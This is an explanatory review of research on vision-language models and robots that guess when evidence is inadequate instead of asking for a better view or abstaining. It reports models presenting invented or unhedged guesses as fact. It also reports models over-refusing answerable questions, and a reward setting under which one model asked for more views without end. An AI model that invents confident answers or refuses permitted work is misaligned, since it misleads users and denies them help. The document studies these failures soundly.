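In one item, the model sees a pile of red blocks and has to say what is behind them. It must choose one of seven options: move the blocks left, move them right, "I cannot tell", screwdriver, banana, vase or spatula.

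If the model moves the blocks left, it receives the same seven options and a new photograph with the blocks one step further along. It normally gets no record of its earlier choices. After seven moves in the same direction, the object is in full view. The 14 photographs form a loop, so if the model keeps going, the blocks return from the other side and cover the object again.

The trial succeeds if the model names the right object before using up its 14 moves. It fails if the model names a wrong object or answers that it cannot tell. Naming the right object from the first photograph also counts as a failure, because that could only be luck.

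A request doesn't lower the score unless the model runs out of moves, so asking is the only sensible first choice here. Abstaining counts as a failure because the list contains a better option, although it may be the right response when nobody can supply another view.

### Clear views and inadequate ones

De Min and colleagues tested 22 models. The models chose the right answer 79.8% of the time on average when shown the clearest image of each item. That average fell to 17.5% when they started from the inadequate image, according to The Decoder's *AI models would rather guess than ask for help, researchers find*. For hidden objects, accuracy fell from 98.3% to 8.2%.

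Almost all of the 8.2% comes from five models. Fifteen of the 22 models got no hidden object right and made almost no requests. InternVL3-1B, one of the smallest, did best at 61.4%. It averaged 2.1 requests per item, so it must usually have named the object while the blocks still covered part of it.

GPT-5.2, the newest model tested but now an old one, scored 24.8% overall and made one request for every five items. It scored 0% on hidden objects and blocked videos, 7.8% on poor viewpoints, 13.6% on sketches, 21.7% on videos that started too early, and 36.6% on degraded photographs. Its average would be much lower without the cropped scenes, where it scored 93.6% while making almost no requests. The other two OpenAI models, o4-mini and GPT-4.1, did about as well on the cropped scenes.

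De Min and colleagues suspect that these models had seen the photographs in training, which outsiders can't check. The crops may also have shown enough of the object for a stronger model to recognize it. Either way, the cropped scenes are weak evidence of whether the OpenAI models ask for help. Over the other six situations, GPT-5.2 averages 13.3%, and InternVL3-1B scores highest of all the models, at 28.8%.

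Larger models recognized more objects in clear views, but this did not reliably carry over.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | Accuracy, clear view | Accuracy, inadequate first view | Requests per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OV | 0.5 | 76.9% | 24.8% | 1.3 |
| LLaVA-OV | 72 | 88.5% | 13.0% | 0.3 |
| InternVL3 | 1 | 76.3% | 27.1% | 0.7 |
| InternVL3 | 78 | 89.4% | 15.6% | 0.1 |

The decline isn't steady either. InternVL3 with 8 billion parameters scored 12.7%, and the version with 38 billion scored 23.0%.

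### How filtering widened the gap

The first image was often adequate, but most of the image collections had no labels indicating when it was. For example, the models immediately identified 55.3% of the degraded photographs. De Min and colleagues therefore removed every item that at least a quarter of the models answered correctly on the first turn. This cut the benchmark from 17,909 items to 7,557 and lowered average first-turn accuracy from 32.5% to 6.4%.

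Guessing at random among the four categories would give 25% accuracy. The models' accuracy was only 6.4%, partly because they often abstain and partly because the filter selected items on which these same models had failed. It kept only items that fewer than a quarter of the models got right on the first turn, so average first-turn accuracy had to be below 25% whatever the images showed. The filter would also keep an item with an adequate first image if enough models misread it.

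The unfiltered results average 41.7% over whole trials and cover every model except GPT-5.2. If accuracy on clear views stayed at 79.8%, the gap would be 38 points instead of 62. It would probably be a little larger than 38, because the restored items are easier and the models should also do better on clear views of them. Still, more than a third of the 62-point gap seems to come from the choice of items.

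The filter doesn't account for the shortage of useful requests. Later turns added little in either case, since accuracy over whole trials was only about 11 points higher than first-turn accuracy with the filter and about 9 points higher without it. The hidden-object scores are identical with and without the filter because a first-turn answer never counts as correct in that test. The fall from 98.3% to 8.2% is therefore much better evidence than the overall average.

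### Requests that could not help

Some models made far more requests than others. De Min and colleagues tested whether the models understood their requests by replacing the useful ones with useless ones from other situations, such as "rewind the video" for a sketch. A model that asks because it expects a better view should not choose these replacements.

LLaVA-OV-7B and InternVL3-8B, which had seldom chosen requests to begin with, chose them 86% and 90% less often when the requests made no sense. Models that had chosen requests more often, including InternVL3-1B, kept choosing the nonsensical ones. A version of LLaVA-NeXT built on the language model Vicuna chose them 49% of the time, compared with 37% for the useful requests.

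So the models that made more requests had mainly been avoiding "I cannot tell" and would choose almost any other option. This raises the score when the other options include useful requests. The models that made fewer requests seem to have been better at identifying which requests made sense, but they tended to abstain.

Listing the requests also prompted the models to make them. In another test, 17 models answered in their own words, and another language model judged whether each reply contained the right answer or a useful request. The best model, the version of LLaVA-NeXT built on the language model Mistral, gave one or the other only 11.7% of the time. It had come last when choosing from a list.

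### Hints, history and worked examples

De Min and colleagues added a one-sentence hint to the free-form questions, inviting the model to say what the user should do if it could not answer. Qwen2.5-VL-72B's score rose from 8.0% to 40.0%, and InternVL3-78B's from 6.8% to 35.7%. On hidden objects, the Qwen model proposed something useful in 63.6% of cases, up from 2.3%.

Larger models now did better. The four Qwen2.5-VL models scored 10.1%, 24.0%, 31.4% and 40.0%, from smallest to largest, and the scores of the five InternVL3 models also rose with size. Larger models apparently can often identify what would help but don't suggest it unprompted. Every image in this test was inadequate, so a model that answered every question with a sensible request would have scored 100%. The test therefore can't show whether larger models would make unnecessary requests.

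When the options were listed, the hints were more specific, such as a reminder that moving the blocks might reveal what was behind them. The average number of requests rose by 1.9, but accuracy rose only from 17.5% to 25.8%. In 16% of trials, the models kept making requests until they reached the limit, sometimes even after getting a clear view. The gains varied widely between models. With hints, o4-mini improved from 34.0% to 55.7%, while GPT-5.2 improved from 24.8% to 32.7%.

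Letting models see their earlier images and choices raised their requests from 0.5 to 1.8 per item and lowered their accuracy by 7 points. Once a model had made a request, it tended to make the same one again. The model using FOVEA did better when it kept its earlier reasoning, but that reasoning could include what each crop had ruled out, while the history here contained only images and choices. De Min and colleagues also shrank the images to 224 pixels on the short side in this condition to save memory, which may account for some of the lost accuracy.

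ProactiveBench gave models worked examples for hidden objects and poor viewpoints, each showing a sequence of requests that led to a correct answer. Increasing the number of examples from one to three raised accuracy from 6.7% to 12.0% on hidden objects and from 11.6% to 12.2% on poor viewpoints. With a single hidden-object example, models often repeated the object named in it or kept asking until the trial ended.

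### Rewarding requests

None of these prompts taught the models when to ask. One way to teach this is to label each case, as *Clarify or Answer* (2026) does when it trains a separate controller on questions marked as needing an answer or a clarification. De Min and colleagues had no such labels, so they used GRPO, the method behind ACTIVE-o3. GRPO reinforces answers that score above their group's average.

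The training set contained about 27,000 examples, 17,000 of them sketches and the rest cropped scenes, with both clear and unclear images. The model produced eight answers for each image. Naming the right category earned a reward of 1, making a valid request earned a fixed reward r, and anything else earned 0.

Suppose r is 0.5 and the image is unclear. The eight answers might be four requests, one lucky guess and three wrong guesses, with an average reward of 0.375. Each request earns 0.5, which is above the average, so training makes the model more likely to ask. On a clear image, the model might give five right answers, two requests and one wrong answer. The average is then 0.75, so training makes requests less likely.

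If a model expects to be right with probability p, its expected reward is p for answering and r for asking, so it should ask whenever p is below r. Shaikh's rule for handing a task to a stronger model uses the same kind of threshold, but with a handover penalty instead of the inconvenience to the user.

The team trained two models with three values of r. The accuracy columns below separate the two situations used in training from the five that were not.

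| Model | r | Familiar situations | Unseen situations | Requests per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT-Mistral-7B | Untrained | 1.3% | 5.8% | 0.3 |
| | 0.5 | 50.5% | 36.4% | 1.1 |
| | 0.75 | 49.6% | 35.4% | 1.1 |
| | 1 | 45.2% | 38.9% | 3.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Untrained | 7.1% | 12.5% | 0.4 |
| | 0.5 | 44.5% | 34.6% | 0.9 |
| | 0.75 | 47.8% | 35.0% | 1.2 |
| | 1 | 45.7% | 5.8% | 15.1 |

With r at 0.5 or 0.75, both trained models beat all 22 untrained ones on overall average, and training took only 8 to 10 hours. The gains on unseen situations were large but uneven. With r at 0.75, the Qwen model rose from 12.4% to 55.6% on videos that started too early, but it reached only 13.6% on hidden objects. It always recognized those objects in a clear view, yet it still hardly ever asked anyone to move the blocks.

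### Asking too much

When r is 1, a request earns as much as a correct answer, so the model gains nothing by risking an answer. Trained with this reward, the Qwen model averaged 60 requests per blocked video and 11.6 per hidden object, though seven in one direction would have uncovered the object completely. Its accuracy on sketches, which it had trained on, fell to zero because it never stopped asking for more detail.

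The LLaVA model's requests did not grow out of control in the same way. Its overall accuracy with r at 1 was 40.7%, its best by a small margin, but it made more than three times as many requests as with r at 0.5. It got much better at blocked videos and much worse at sketches and degraded photographs.

Training used single exchanges, so it never included a long series of unhelpful requests. Training on complete trials with a fixed penalty for each request would directly discourage such a series. *AQuA* (2026) reports that small vision models learned to ask mainly when a question was highly ambiguous, so small models need not ask indiscriminately.

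De Min and colleagues report requests separately from accuracy, so readers must decide how many requests a correct answer justifies. That depends on who has to take the next picture. Blind and low-vision participants in *It's trained by non-disabled people* (2025) wanted better guidance on retaking photographs, but some said they had to control their breathing to avoid blur, and others found it hard to angle the camera. The study recommends improving the models first, so that users have less work to do.

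## Questions that an image cannot answer

In ProactiveBench, a better view was always available, but in other settings there is often none. A model that receives one photograph and one question can only answer or abstain, and it should abstain if the photograph doesn't show enough to determine the answer.

### Hidden objects and misleading perspective

In *Seeing Isn't Knowing*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight vision-language models on computer-generated rooms. The researchers knew the size and position of every object, so they could hide one or move the camera without changing the facts about the room. They always included "Cannot determine" among the options and told the models to choose it if the image didn't provide enough evidence.

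In some pictures, a piece of furniture hid more than 95% of another object, so questions about the hidden object's size or position were unanswerable. In others, the camera was closer to one of two similar objects, such as chairs or paintings, which made the closer one look larger than it was.

Precision and recall measure whether a model abstains on the right questions. Precision is the share of its abstentions that fall on unanswerable questions, and recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstains. If 22 of 100 questions are unanswerable, and a model abstains on 11 of those and on 9 answerable ones, its precision is 11/20, or 55%, and its recall is 11/22, or 50%. A model that always abstained would have 100% recall but only 22% precision.

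| Model | Hidden objects: recall | Hidden objects: precision | Perspective: recall | Perspective: precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 63.6% | 41.9% | 38.3% | 46.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.4% | 61.8% | 6.2% | 73.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.4% | 50.7% | 4.8% | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21.1% | 52.5% | 16.7% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 8.4% | 62.9% | 8.9% | 61.5% |

No model exceeded 55% on both measures in either test. Gemini 3 Flash came closest, in the hidden-object test. In the perspective test, 46.6% of the pictures were misleading, so a model that abstained at random would have the same precision. GPT-4o's precision was 46.8%, so its abstentions were almost no better than random at identifying misleading pictures.

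Low recall matters less for perspective, because a viewer can sometimes work out the true sizes from other cues in the picture. But seven of the eight models chose the object that looked larger in 55–68% of the misleading pictures, and none gave the true size relation in more than a third of them.

Real photographs produced the same mistake. The researchers collected two photographs of each pair of similar objects, one taken from nearer each object. GPT-5-mini gave contradictory answers for 30 of 35 pairs, favoring the nearer object each time, so at least one of the two answers for each of those pairs was wrong.

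GPT-5.4 chose correctly 70.9% of the time when asked which of five views would best settle a question. When it was shown a misleading view and had to either answer correctly or abstain and then choose a better view, it succeeded only 28.5% of the time. The models in ProactiveBench were similarly better at identifying a useful request than at making it unprompted.

A prompt to check the evidence before answering raised GPT-5-mini's recall on hidden objects from 8.4% to 30.4%, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions from 66.2% to 54.7%. When perspective affected how large objects looked, a second view helped more than extra information about the first. The second view raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's correct size comparisons from 25% to 51%, while a map of estimated distances raised them only to 33%. With the map, the model also more often chose the object that looked larger.

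### Blurred, missing and ambiguous pictures

In *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026) took questions from 12 benchmarks and blurred each picture in seven steps until the outlines of objects had vanished. They counted an answer as persistent only if the model repeated it at every step. On average across the benchmarks, the share of persistent answers was 32% for Qwen2.5-VL-3B, 29% for the 7-billion-parameter version and 48% for LLaVA-7B. In one case, a model kept answering that some cows were eating hay, though the benchmark's answer was grain. As the blur increased, the model's explanation shifted from what was visible to what cows usually eat.

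On RePOPE, which asks whether a particular object is in the picture, about half the answers persisted. Of these, 93.3% were correct, although accuracy on all the questions had fallen from 92.7% to 56.8%. Zhou and colleagues take this as a sign that benchmarks reward answers that don't depend on visual detail.

The RePOPE figures could also come from a model that interprets sharp pictures well and answers "no" whenever it can't recognize anything. If "no" is the correct answer half the time, roughly half of the model's answers will stay the same when the pictures become unrecognizable, and most of those will be correct, while its overall accuracy will fall to about 50%. The figures therefore show that the model answered questions about pictures in which nothing was recognizable, but they don't prove that it ignored the sharp ones.

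The 1,300 questions in *OneScene-Bench* are about pairs of photographs of the same place. Suhas, Das and colleagues (2026) gave four models the questions without the photographs. Qwen3-VL-32B, InternVL3.5-38B and LLaVA-OneVision-2-8B never refused to answer. Gemma-4-31B refused 593 of the 600 questions about consistency and distance but only 21 of the 700 that asked it to count objects.

The prompts may have discouraged refusals, because the counting prompt required one integer with no explanation and the others also prescribed the form of the answer. A model that never refused may have been following the format, but it still gave the user an invented answer. The four models' invented counts were correct 34–41% of the time when both missing photographs showed the same objects.

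A picture can also be clear and still support two answers. People can see the duck-rabbit drawing as either animal but usually report only one at a time. In *(How) Do MLLMs Report Bistable Images Like Humans?*, Takatsuki, Doi and colleagues (2026) showed five LLaVA models this drawing and 50 generated pictures that change from one animal to the other when rotated. They asked the models to list every animal in each image.

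Rotating a picture slightly could change the answer, as could a hint such as "It's Easter." One model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, rarely named both the duck and the rabbit. Even at the angle where the two readings were equally likely, the probability of a response naming more than one animal was only about 10%. For pictures of a duck and a rabbit side by side, it was at least 98%, so the model could list two animals when a picture contained two.

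All five models described the ambiguous pictures as containing one object, which may be why they gave it one name. At the balance point, the model's internal probabilities show that "rabbit" and "bird" were equally likely answers, but a user who reads only "rabbit" cannot tell.

### Partial evidence in video

When the evidence narrows the possibilities without settling the question, the best response is a guess that the user can recognize as a guess. To test this, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Out of Sight, Not Out of Clues*, built ClueProbe, a set of 1,721 questions about 598 short videos. They labeled each question answerable, guessable or unanswerable. In one guessable example, a worker scrapes a patch of floor beside finished flooring, and the question is what work will follow. The video ends before showing it, but the finished floor is a strong clue.

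The team tested ten models with two prompts, one that asked only for a brief answer and one that also let the model give a hedged guess or refuse to answer.

| Model | Unanswerable: refused, plain prompt | Unanswerable: refused, choice offered | Guessable: good hedged guess, choice offered | Guessable: refused, choice offered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 47.9% | 78.0% | 49.8% | 19.6% |
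| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 39.4% | 86.2% | 24.3% | 34.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.6% | 86.8% | 1.6% | 51.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 26.5% | 75.8% | 28.8% | 28.7% |

With the plain prompt, the models gave the answer that the clue supported on 76.8% of guessable questions, compared with 47.6% when they had no video, so they were evidently using the clues. But they presented nearly all of these answers as fact, and no model gave a good hedged guess more than 3.3% of the time. Offering the choice mostly led to more refusals, including on questions that the clues could have helped with.

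A model's refusal rate without an image may not predict how it handles an inadequate one. With the plain prompt, GPT-6.1 Terra refused 47.9% of the unanswerable questions when it had the video but only 5.2% when it had none. On a smaller set of questions, it refused 73% of those about a blank video but only 40% of those about an ordinary video that didn't contain the answer.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-VL-8B on the same 546 questions. The training answers differed only for the 147 guessable questions. One copy learned to refuse them, and the other learned to reply "Probably X, because C", where C was the clue.

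The copy trained to refuse refused 91.6% of guessable test questions, and its refusals of answerable questions rose from 2.7% to 15.7%. The copy trained to guess gave good hedged guesses 40.4% of the time, and its refusals of answerable questions did not increase. But its accuracy on answerable questions fell by about 6 points, because it now hedged some answers that it should have stated plainly. The original model could apparently already use the clues, and a few examples taught it how to report them.

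### Not knowing and not saying

A model may fail to abstain because its internal activity doesn't reflect that evidence is missing, or because the activity does reflect this but doesn't affect the answer. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) tried to separate these cases using ordinary photographs and 300 test questions. Half of the questions were unanswerable, and most of those concerned something too small to make out or hidden from view.

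Eight open models abstained on an average of 11.4% of unanswerable questions when simply asked them, and three closed models abstained on 16.3%. When asked instead whether a viewer could reliably answer from the image, the open models correctly answered no for 78.0% of these questions and the closed models for 94.9%.

Part of this improvement came from a general tendency to call questions unanswerable. Claude Haiku 4.5 identified 98.7% of the unanswerable questions but accepted only 38.4% of the answerable ones. GPT-5.4-mini provides better evidence of a real gap between recognizing unanswerable questions and declining to answer them. It identified 89.4% of the unanswerable questions and accepted 90.1% of the answerable ones, but when simply asked to answer, it abstained on only 11.9% of the unanswerable ones.

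He and Chen also looked for a signal inside the models. At each layer, they took the model's state just before it wrote its first word, which is a long list of numbers, and averaged these lists separately over answerable and unanswerable training questions. Subtracting one average from the other gives a direction, and a new question's position along it scores how answerable the question appears.

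Researchers derived a direction in Qwen2.5-VL-3B's internal activity while asking the model whether it could answer a question, then used that direction to score questions while the model was simply answering. Given one answerable and one unanswerable question, the score ranked them correctly 90% of the time. The model's activity therefore contained information about whether a question was answerable even when nobody had asked for it. This doesn't prove that the model used the information, since patterns in a model's activity can have no effect on its output.

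The proposed remedy, Rep2Act, makes the model write a decision to answer or abstain before anything else. A small classifier reads the internal signal, and the system combines the classifier's output with the probabilities the model gives to the two decisions. Training penalizes nearly equal probabilities for the two decisions, as well as explanations that would fit the opposite decision.

After training, the 3-billion-parameter model abstained on 129 of the 150 unanswerable questions, up from 20. It also refused 20 of the 150 answerable questions, up from none. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse an invented answer is than a needless refusal.

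The improvement carried over poorly to other tests. On UNK-VQA, an older set of altered images and questions, Rep2Act correctly decided whether to answer 55.4% of the time, compared with 53.8% for always abstaining. The signal seems to reflect the kinds of missing evidence in the training questions more than a general sense of what the model can't know.

*Dr. No* (Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues, 2026) changes a model's behavior without retraining it. It uses a sparse autoencoder, which breaks the model's internal activity into many separate features, to find some that are more active when the model correctly abstains and others that are more active when it correctly answers. While the model reads a new question, the method strengthens three of the abstention features and weakens three of the answering features. It intervenes more strongly if the abstention features are already active.

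Steering LLaVA-1.6-7B raised its correct abstentions on UNK-VQA from 33.2% to 50.3% but lowered its correct answers from 37.5% to 31.5%. A written instruction to abstain when the evidence was insufficient made the model abstain far too often, with 93.8% correct abstentions and only 6.1% correct answers.

The instruction worked better on another benchmark, MM-UPD, which pairs each solvable question with an unsolvable version. The scores below count a pair only if the model answers the solvable version correctly and abstains on the unsolvable one.

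| Why the question is unsolvable | Unchanged model | Instruction | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| The correct option is missing | 24.6% | 37.7% | 30.2% |
| The options don't fit the question | 37.2% | 50.5% | 45.5% |
| The question doesn't fit the picture | 53.4% | 52.3% | 57.6% |

So steering beat one added sentence in only one of the three cases, but it worked better on text. On mathematical problems from AbstentionBench, a 2025 benchmark that pairs answerable questions with unanswerable ones, steering raised Qwen3.5-2B's correct abstentions from 71.0% to 88.2% and lowered its correct answers only from 71.3% to 69.2%. Hasanov and colleagues conclude that no single internal signal governs abstention, and the weak transfer of Rep2Act is consistent with that conclusion.

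### Why guessing pays

In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) compare models to students facing a hard exam. If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a student should always guess, because even a guess with a one-in-four chance of being right earns 0.25 points on average. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks, including GPQA and SWE-bench, that give no credit for expressing uncertainty.

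A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a correct answer scores 1, abstaining scores 0 and an error loses k points. A model that is right with probability p expects to score

p − k(1 − p)

from answering. This is above zero only if p/(1 − p) is greater than k. If the examiner sets k at t/(1 − t), the condition becomes p > t, so t is the confidence a model needs before it should answer.

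For t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model with 90% confidence has an expected score of 0.9 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.6 points and should answer. At 60% confidence, the expected score is 0.6 − 3 × 0.4 = −0.6 points, so the model should abstain. The driver's break-even probability comes from the same kind of comparison. With t = 0, there is no penalty, so any chance of being right justifies an answer.

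The scoring rule can change which model looks best. The table applies the rule to the hidden-object results of Zhang, Wang and colleagues, with scores calculated from their accuracy, precision and recall figures. All abstentions score zero.

| Model | Correct answers per 100 | Abstentions | Wrong answers | Score, no penalty | Score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 52 | 3 | 45 | 52 | −85 |
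| Gemini 3 Flash | 49 | 18 | 32 | 49 | −48 |
| GPT-4o | 34 | 33 | 33 | 34 | −63 |

GPT-5-mini ranks first without a penalty and last with one. Under the penalty, all three models would have scored higher by abstaining on every question. But they might have answered fewer questions if their prompts had mentioned the penalty.

Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change their scoring. They expect separate tests for invented answers to help less, because developers would still optimize for leaderboards that reward guessing. The fine-tuning experiment with ClueProbe fits their argument, since changing the target answers to 147 questions was enough to change how a model handled partial evidence. The experiment did not test whether benchmark scoring caused the model's original behavior.

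A penalty also can't help an overconfident model, which will keep answering and losing points. Users can't rely on its wording to warn them either. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge. The models gave 471 answers to questions that lacked necessary context, but they mentioned the gap or stated their assumptions in only 27.

Training a model to reason at length before answering does not consistently help it refuse unanswerable questions. AbstentionBench, by Polina Kirichenko and her colleagues, is subtitled "Reasoning LLMs Fail on Unanswerable Questions". The newer ClueProbe results are mixed. With the plain prompt, the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B refused 26.5% of unanswerable questions, compared with 10.6% for the standard version. When the prompt offered a choice, the reasoning version made far more good guesses but refused fewer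 unanswerable questions, 75.8% against 86.8%.

The difference was largest for unanswerable questions about why something happened. The reasoning version refused 27.0% of them and the standard version 70.7%. A plausible story can pass for an answer to these questions, and a model that reasons at length may be better at producing one. But this comparison covers only two models and can't show which part of their training made the difference.

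## Robots that search before they act

A robot that can't tell which object it should fetch can move its camera, lift whatever is in the way, or ask somebody. All of these take time, but a robot that grasps too soon may bring back the wrong object.

*Selective Commitment for Language-Guided Object Retrieval under Partial Observability* (Koh, Dinesh and colleagues, 2026) presents a system that lets a robot arm fetch an object described in words, such as a red cup inside a box. The object may be in plain view, partly hidden, under a cover, easy to confuse with a nearby object, or missing.

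### What the robot keeps track of

The system records the position and appearance of every object it has found, even those now out of view. For each object, one hypothesis is that it is the target and lies inside the container, and another is that it is the target and lies outside. Two further hypotheses are that the target is present but not yet found, and that it is absent. The starting probabilities, which come from trial runs, are 19% for "absent", 33% for "not yet found", and 48% shared equally among the objects in the first view. When a later view reveals new objects, the system transfers 64% of the "not yet found" probability to them.

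At each view, a vision-language model answers four questions about each object: whether its color, shape and markings fit the description, and whether it is inside the container. The model can also answer "can't tell." The system then updates its belief by Bayes' rule, using how often the model gave each answer from that viewpoint in the trial runs.

Repeated looks at one object tend to share errors, so the system gives each later look less weight by raising the likelihood ratio from the nth look to the power 1/√n. If three looks each favor a hypothesis by 4 to 1, their ratios become 4, 2.7 and 2.2, which multiply to 24 instead of 64.

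In one simulated run, belief in the correct object rose from 29% to 80% after a view from the right, and to over 99.9% after a close view from above. The last view multiplied the odds by about 250, which is a large change to base on one image and a fallible model. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that the discount doesn't guarantee calibration.

### Choosing what to do next

The system gives every action a penalty and picks the one with the lowest expected total penalty, planning up to three information-gathering actions ahead. The variable b is the belief that an object is the target and is in the location given in the instruction.

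| Action | Penalty |
|---|---|
| View from the right | 0.004 |
| Close view from above | 0.005 |
| Remove the cover | 0.160 |
| Grasp | 0.008 + (1 − b) + 0.07b |
| Abstain | 0.8 × (1 − probability that the target is absent) |

The 0.07b term accounts for failed grasps of the right object. With b at 0.95 and a 2% chance that the target is absent, the penalty is 0.13 for grasping and 0.78 for abstaining. If both probabilities are 40%, the penalty is 0.64 for grasping and 0.48 for abstaining. Another view adds so little penalty that it is worth taking if it might change the choice at all, while removing the cover is worthwhile only if the expected reduction in penalty is 40 times as large.

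The robot may grasp an object only if the arm can reach it and only one hypothesis is left after the robot rules out those with a probability below 6.3%. It may abstain only when it has run out of looks or when "absent" is the only hypothesis left.

### Results against other systems

Koh and colleagues compared their system with four others, which they adapted to the same simulated robot. They ran five episodes of each situation and lost two to timeouts.

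| System | Visible | Partly hidden | Covered | Ambiguous | Absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selective Commitment | 5/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 3/5 | 5/5 | 19/25 |
| IntroPlan | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 2/5 | 5/5 | 12/25 |
| RoboEXP | 2/5 | 0/5 | 5/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 7/25 |
| DovSG | 2/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/4 | 5/5 | 7/24 |
| ActPerMoMa | 0/5 | 0/5 | 0/5 | 1/4 | 5/5 | 6/24 |

RoboEXP, which takes the first feasible interaction, always succeeded when there was a cover to remove and never succeeded when the target was absent. But committing too early can't explain all the failures. ActPerMoMa did barely better than a robot that always abstained, which would succeed in 5 of 25 episodes.

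The lead over IntroPlan is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (57–89% and 30–67%) and the team had used the same test episodes while developing its own system. Removing memory across views reduced successes with partly hidden targets from three to zero but raised successes with covered targets from three to five. Two simplified versions scored 20 and 21. Dropping the 6.3% rule changed no total, so the penalties alone may have been enough to prevent rash grasps.

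The system also doesn't count a failed search as evidence that the target is absent. A thorough search that finds nothing should make absence more probable, just as a sharp crop with no flag in it should make a vision model look elsewhere. But here "not yet found" stays 1.8 times as probable as "absent" until new objects appear. The robot's perfect record with absent targets is therefore probably due more to running out of looks than to inferring that the target was absent.

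### The next best view

Robots chose their views by calculation long before vision-language models. *Map Space Belief Prediction for Manipulation-Enhanced Mapping* (2025) describes the usual method, next-best-view planning, as generating candidate views and then scoring each one, usually by expected information gain. A mobile robot also has to travel, so *Gaussian Process Autonomous Mapping and Exploration for Range Sensing Mobile Robots* (2016) scores a destination as

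utility = α × expected information gain − path length

where α is the distance the robot is willing to travel for one bit.

Suppose a robot gives a mug a 50% chance of being its target. A view 0.2 meters away would give the right answer 80% of the time, and a view 1 meter away 95%.

| View | Expected gain (bits) | Distance (m) | Utility, α = 1.5 | Utility, α = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.28 | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.63 |
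| Far | 0.71 | 1.0 | 0.07 | 1.14 |

The robot goes to the near view if α is 1.5 and to the far one if α is 3. The formula doesn't determine what α should be, because bits don't measure how much a mistake matters.

*Nonmyopic View Planning for Active Object Detection* (Atanasov, Sankaran and colleagues, 2013) used the penalty for a wrong decision as its measure instead of bits of information. A simulated camera had to decide whether an object was a particular bottle and, if so, which of six ways it faced. An error added 75 to the camera's penalty total, and each measurement added 1 plus the distance moved. A single view gave an average total of 31.5. Choosing each view by information gain per unit of movement reduced this to 19.3, and planning whole sequences of views with a Bellman equation reduced it to 15.9.

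Much of the benefit came from choosing when to stop measuring. The information-gain planner stopped once a hypothesis reached 60%, regardless of the stakes. When the object was not the bottle, it took 5.3 measurements on average and was right 94.7% of the time, while the Bellman planner took 2.1 and was right 93.2% of the time.

The same problem affects mapping. *Information Gain Is Not All You Need* (2025) points out that robots that prioritize information gain explore quickly at first but can take longer to finish, presumably because they leave small gaps they must return to. Planners still use information gain, but with adjustments. For example, *Object- and Task-Aware Active Perception for Safe Navigation of Mobile Manipulators* (2026) gives more weight to uncertainty along the robot's planned path.

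### Exploring until one answer is left

In *Explore until Confident*, Ren, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied robots that explore a home to answer a multiple-choice question, such as whether the dishwasher is open. Their vision-language model gave confident answers even when the robot faced a blank wall, so the robot stopped exploring too soon if it stopped once its answer seemed certain.

Their remedy was conformal prediction, which uses past cases with known answers to turn a model's scores into a set of answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. After each view, the model gives a probability for every answer and a relevance score between 0 and 1 for the view. Each answer then receives a penalty:

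penalty = relevance × (1 − probability)

The robot permanently strikes out any answer whose penalty exceeds a threshold, and stops when one is left.

Suppose the team sets the threshold using records of nine earlier searches. For each search, they find the largest penalty that the right answer received, then sort the results: 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20, 0.30, 0.35, 0.45, 0.60 and 0.85. For an 80% guarantee, they take number (9 + 1) × 0.8 = 8 on the list, which is 0.60. If the next search is like the earlier ones, the right answer's largest penalty is equally likely to fall in any of the ten possible places in the order. There is therefore at least an 80% chance that it is no higher than 0.60, in which case the robot never strikes out the right answer.

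Now the robot looks for a set of keys. Each cell gives the model's probability, with the penalty in brackets.

| View | Relevance | Kitchen | Hall | Bedroom | Study | Answers left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blank wall | 0.1 | 0.90 (0.01) | 0.05 (0.10) | 0.03 (0.10) | 0.02 (0.10) | All four |
| Doorway | 0.7 | 0.35 (0.46) | 0.50 (0.35) | 0.10 (0.63) | 0.05 (0.67) | Kitchen, hall |
| Hall table | 0.9 | 0.08 (0.83) | 0.88 (0.11) | 0.02 (0.88) | 0.02 (0.88) | Hall |

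The model was 90% sure of the kitchen when it saw the wall, but the low relevance score kept that view from eliminating anything.

The guarantee is that the right answer survives in 80% of all searches, but an individual final answer may be less than 80% certain. If only half of the searches end with a single answer and all the errors occur in those, 40% of the single answers could be wrong. If a robot runs out of time with several answers left, it uses the model's best guess from the most relevant view, and the guarantee doesn't cover that guess.

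Ren and colleagues used 300 questions to set the threshold and 200 to test it. Their robot needed 71% of the allowed steps to answer 58% of the questions correctly, while one that stopped at a fixed relevance score needed 85%. Success leveled off at around 60% even when the robot used every allowed step, mainly because the model misread views that showed the relevant object. Calibration can't correct these errors and can only keep more answers under consideration when the model is unreliable.

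Koh and colleagues set their 6.3% threshold in a similar way, using 20 calibration runs. In at least two of the runs, the probability the robot assigned to the correct interpretation fell to 6.3% or less at some point, so the robot can't safely rule out any interpretation more probable than that. Koh and colleagues had inspected these runs during development, so they claim no guarantee.

### When a new building breaks the guarantee

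The guarantee covers homes the robot has never seen, provided they come from the same population as the calibration homes. It does not cover a robot calibrated in homes and then sent to a hospital. If dim corridors there pushed the right answer's penalty above 0.60 in four searches out of ten, the guaranteed 80% would fall to 60% in practice, and the robot could not detect the drop from its own calculations.

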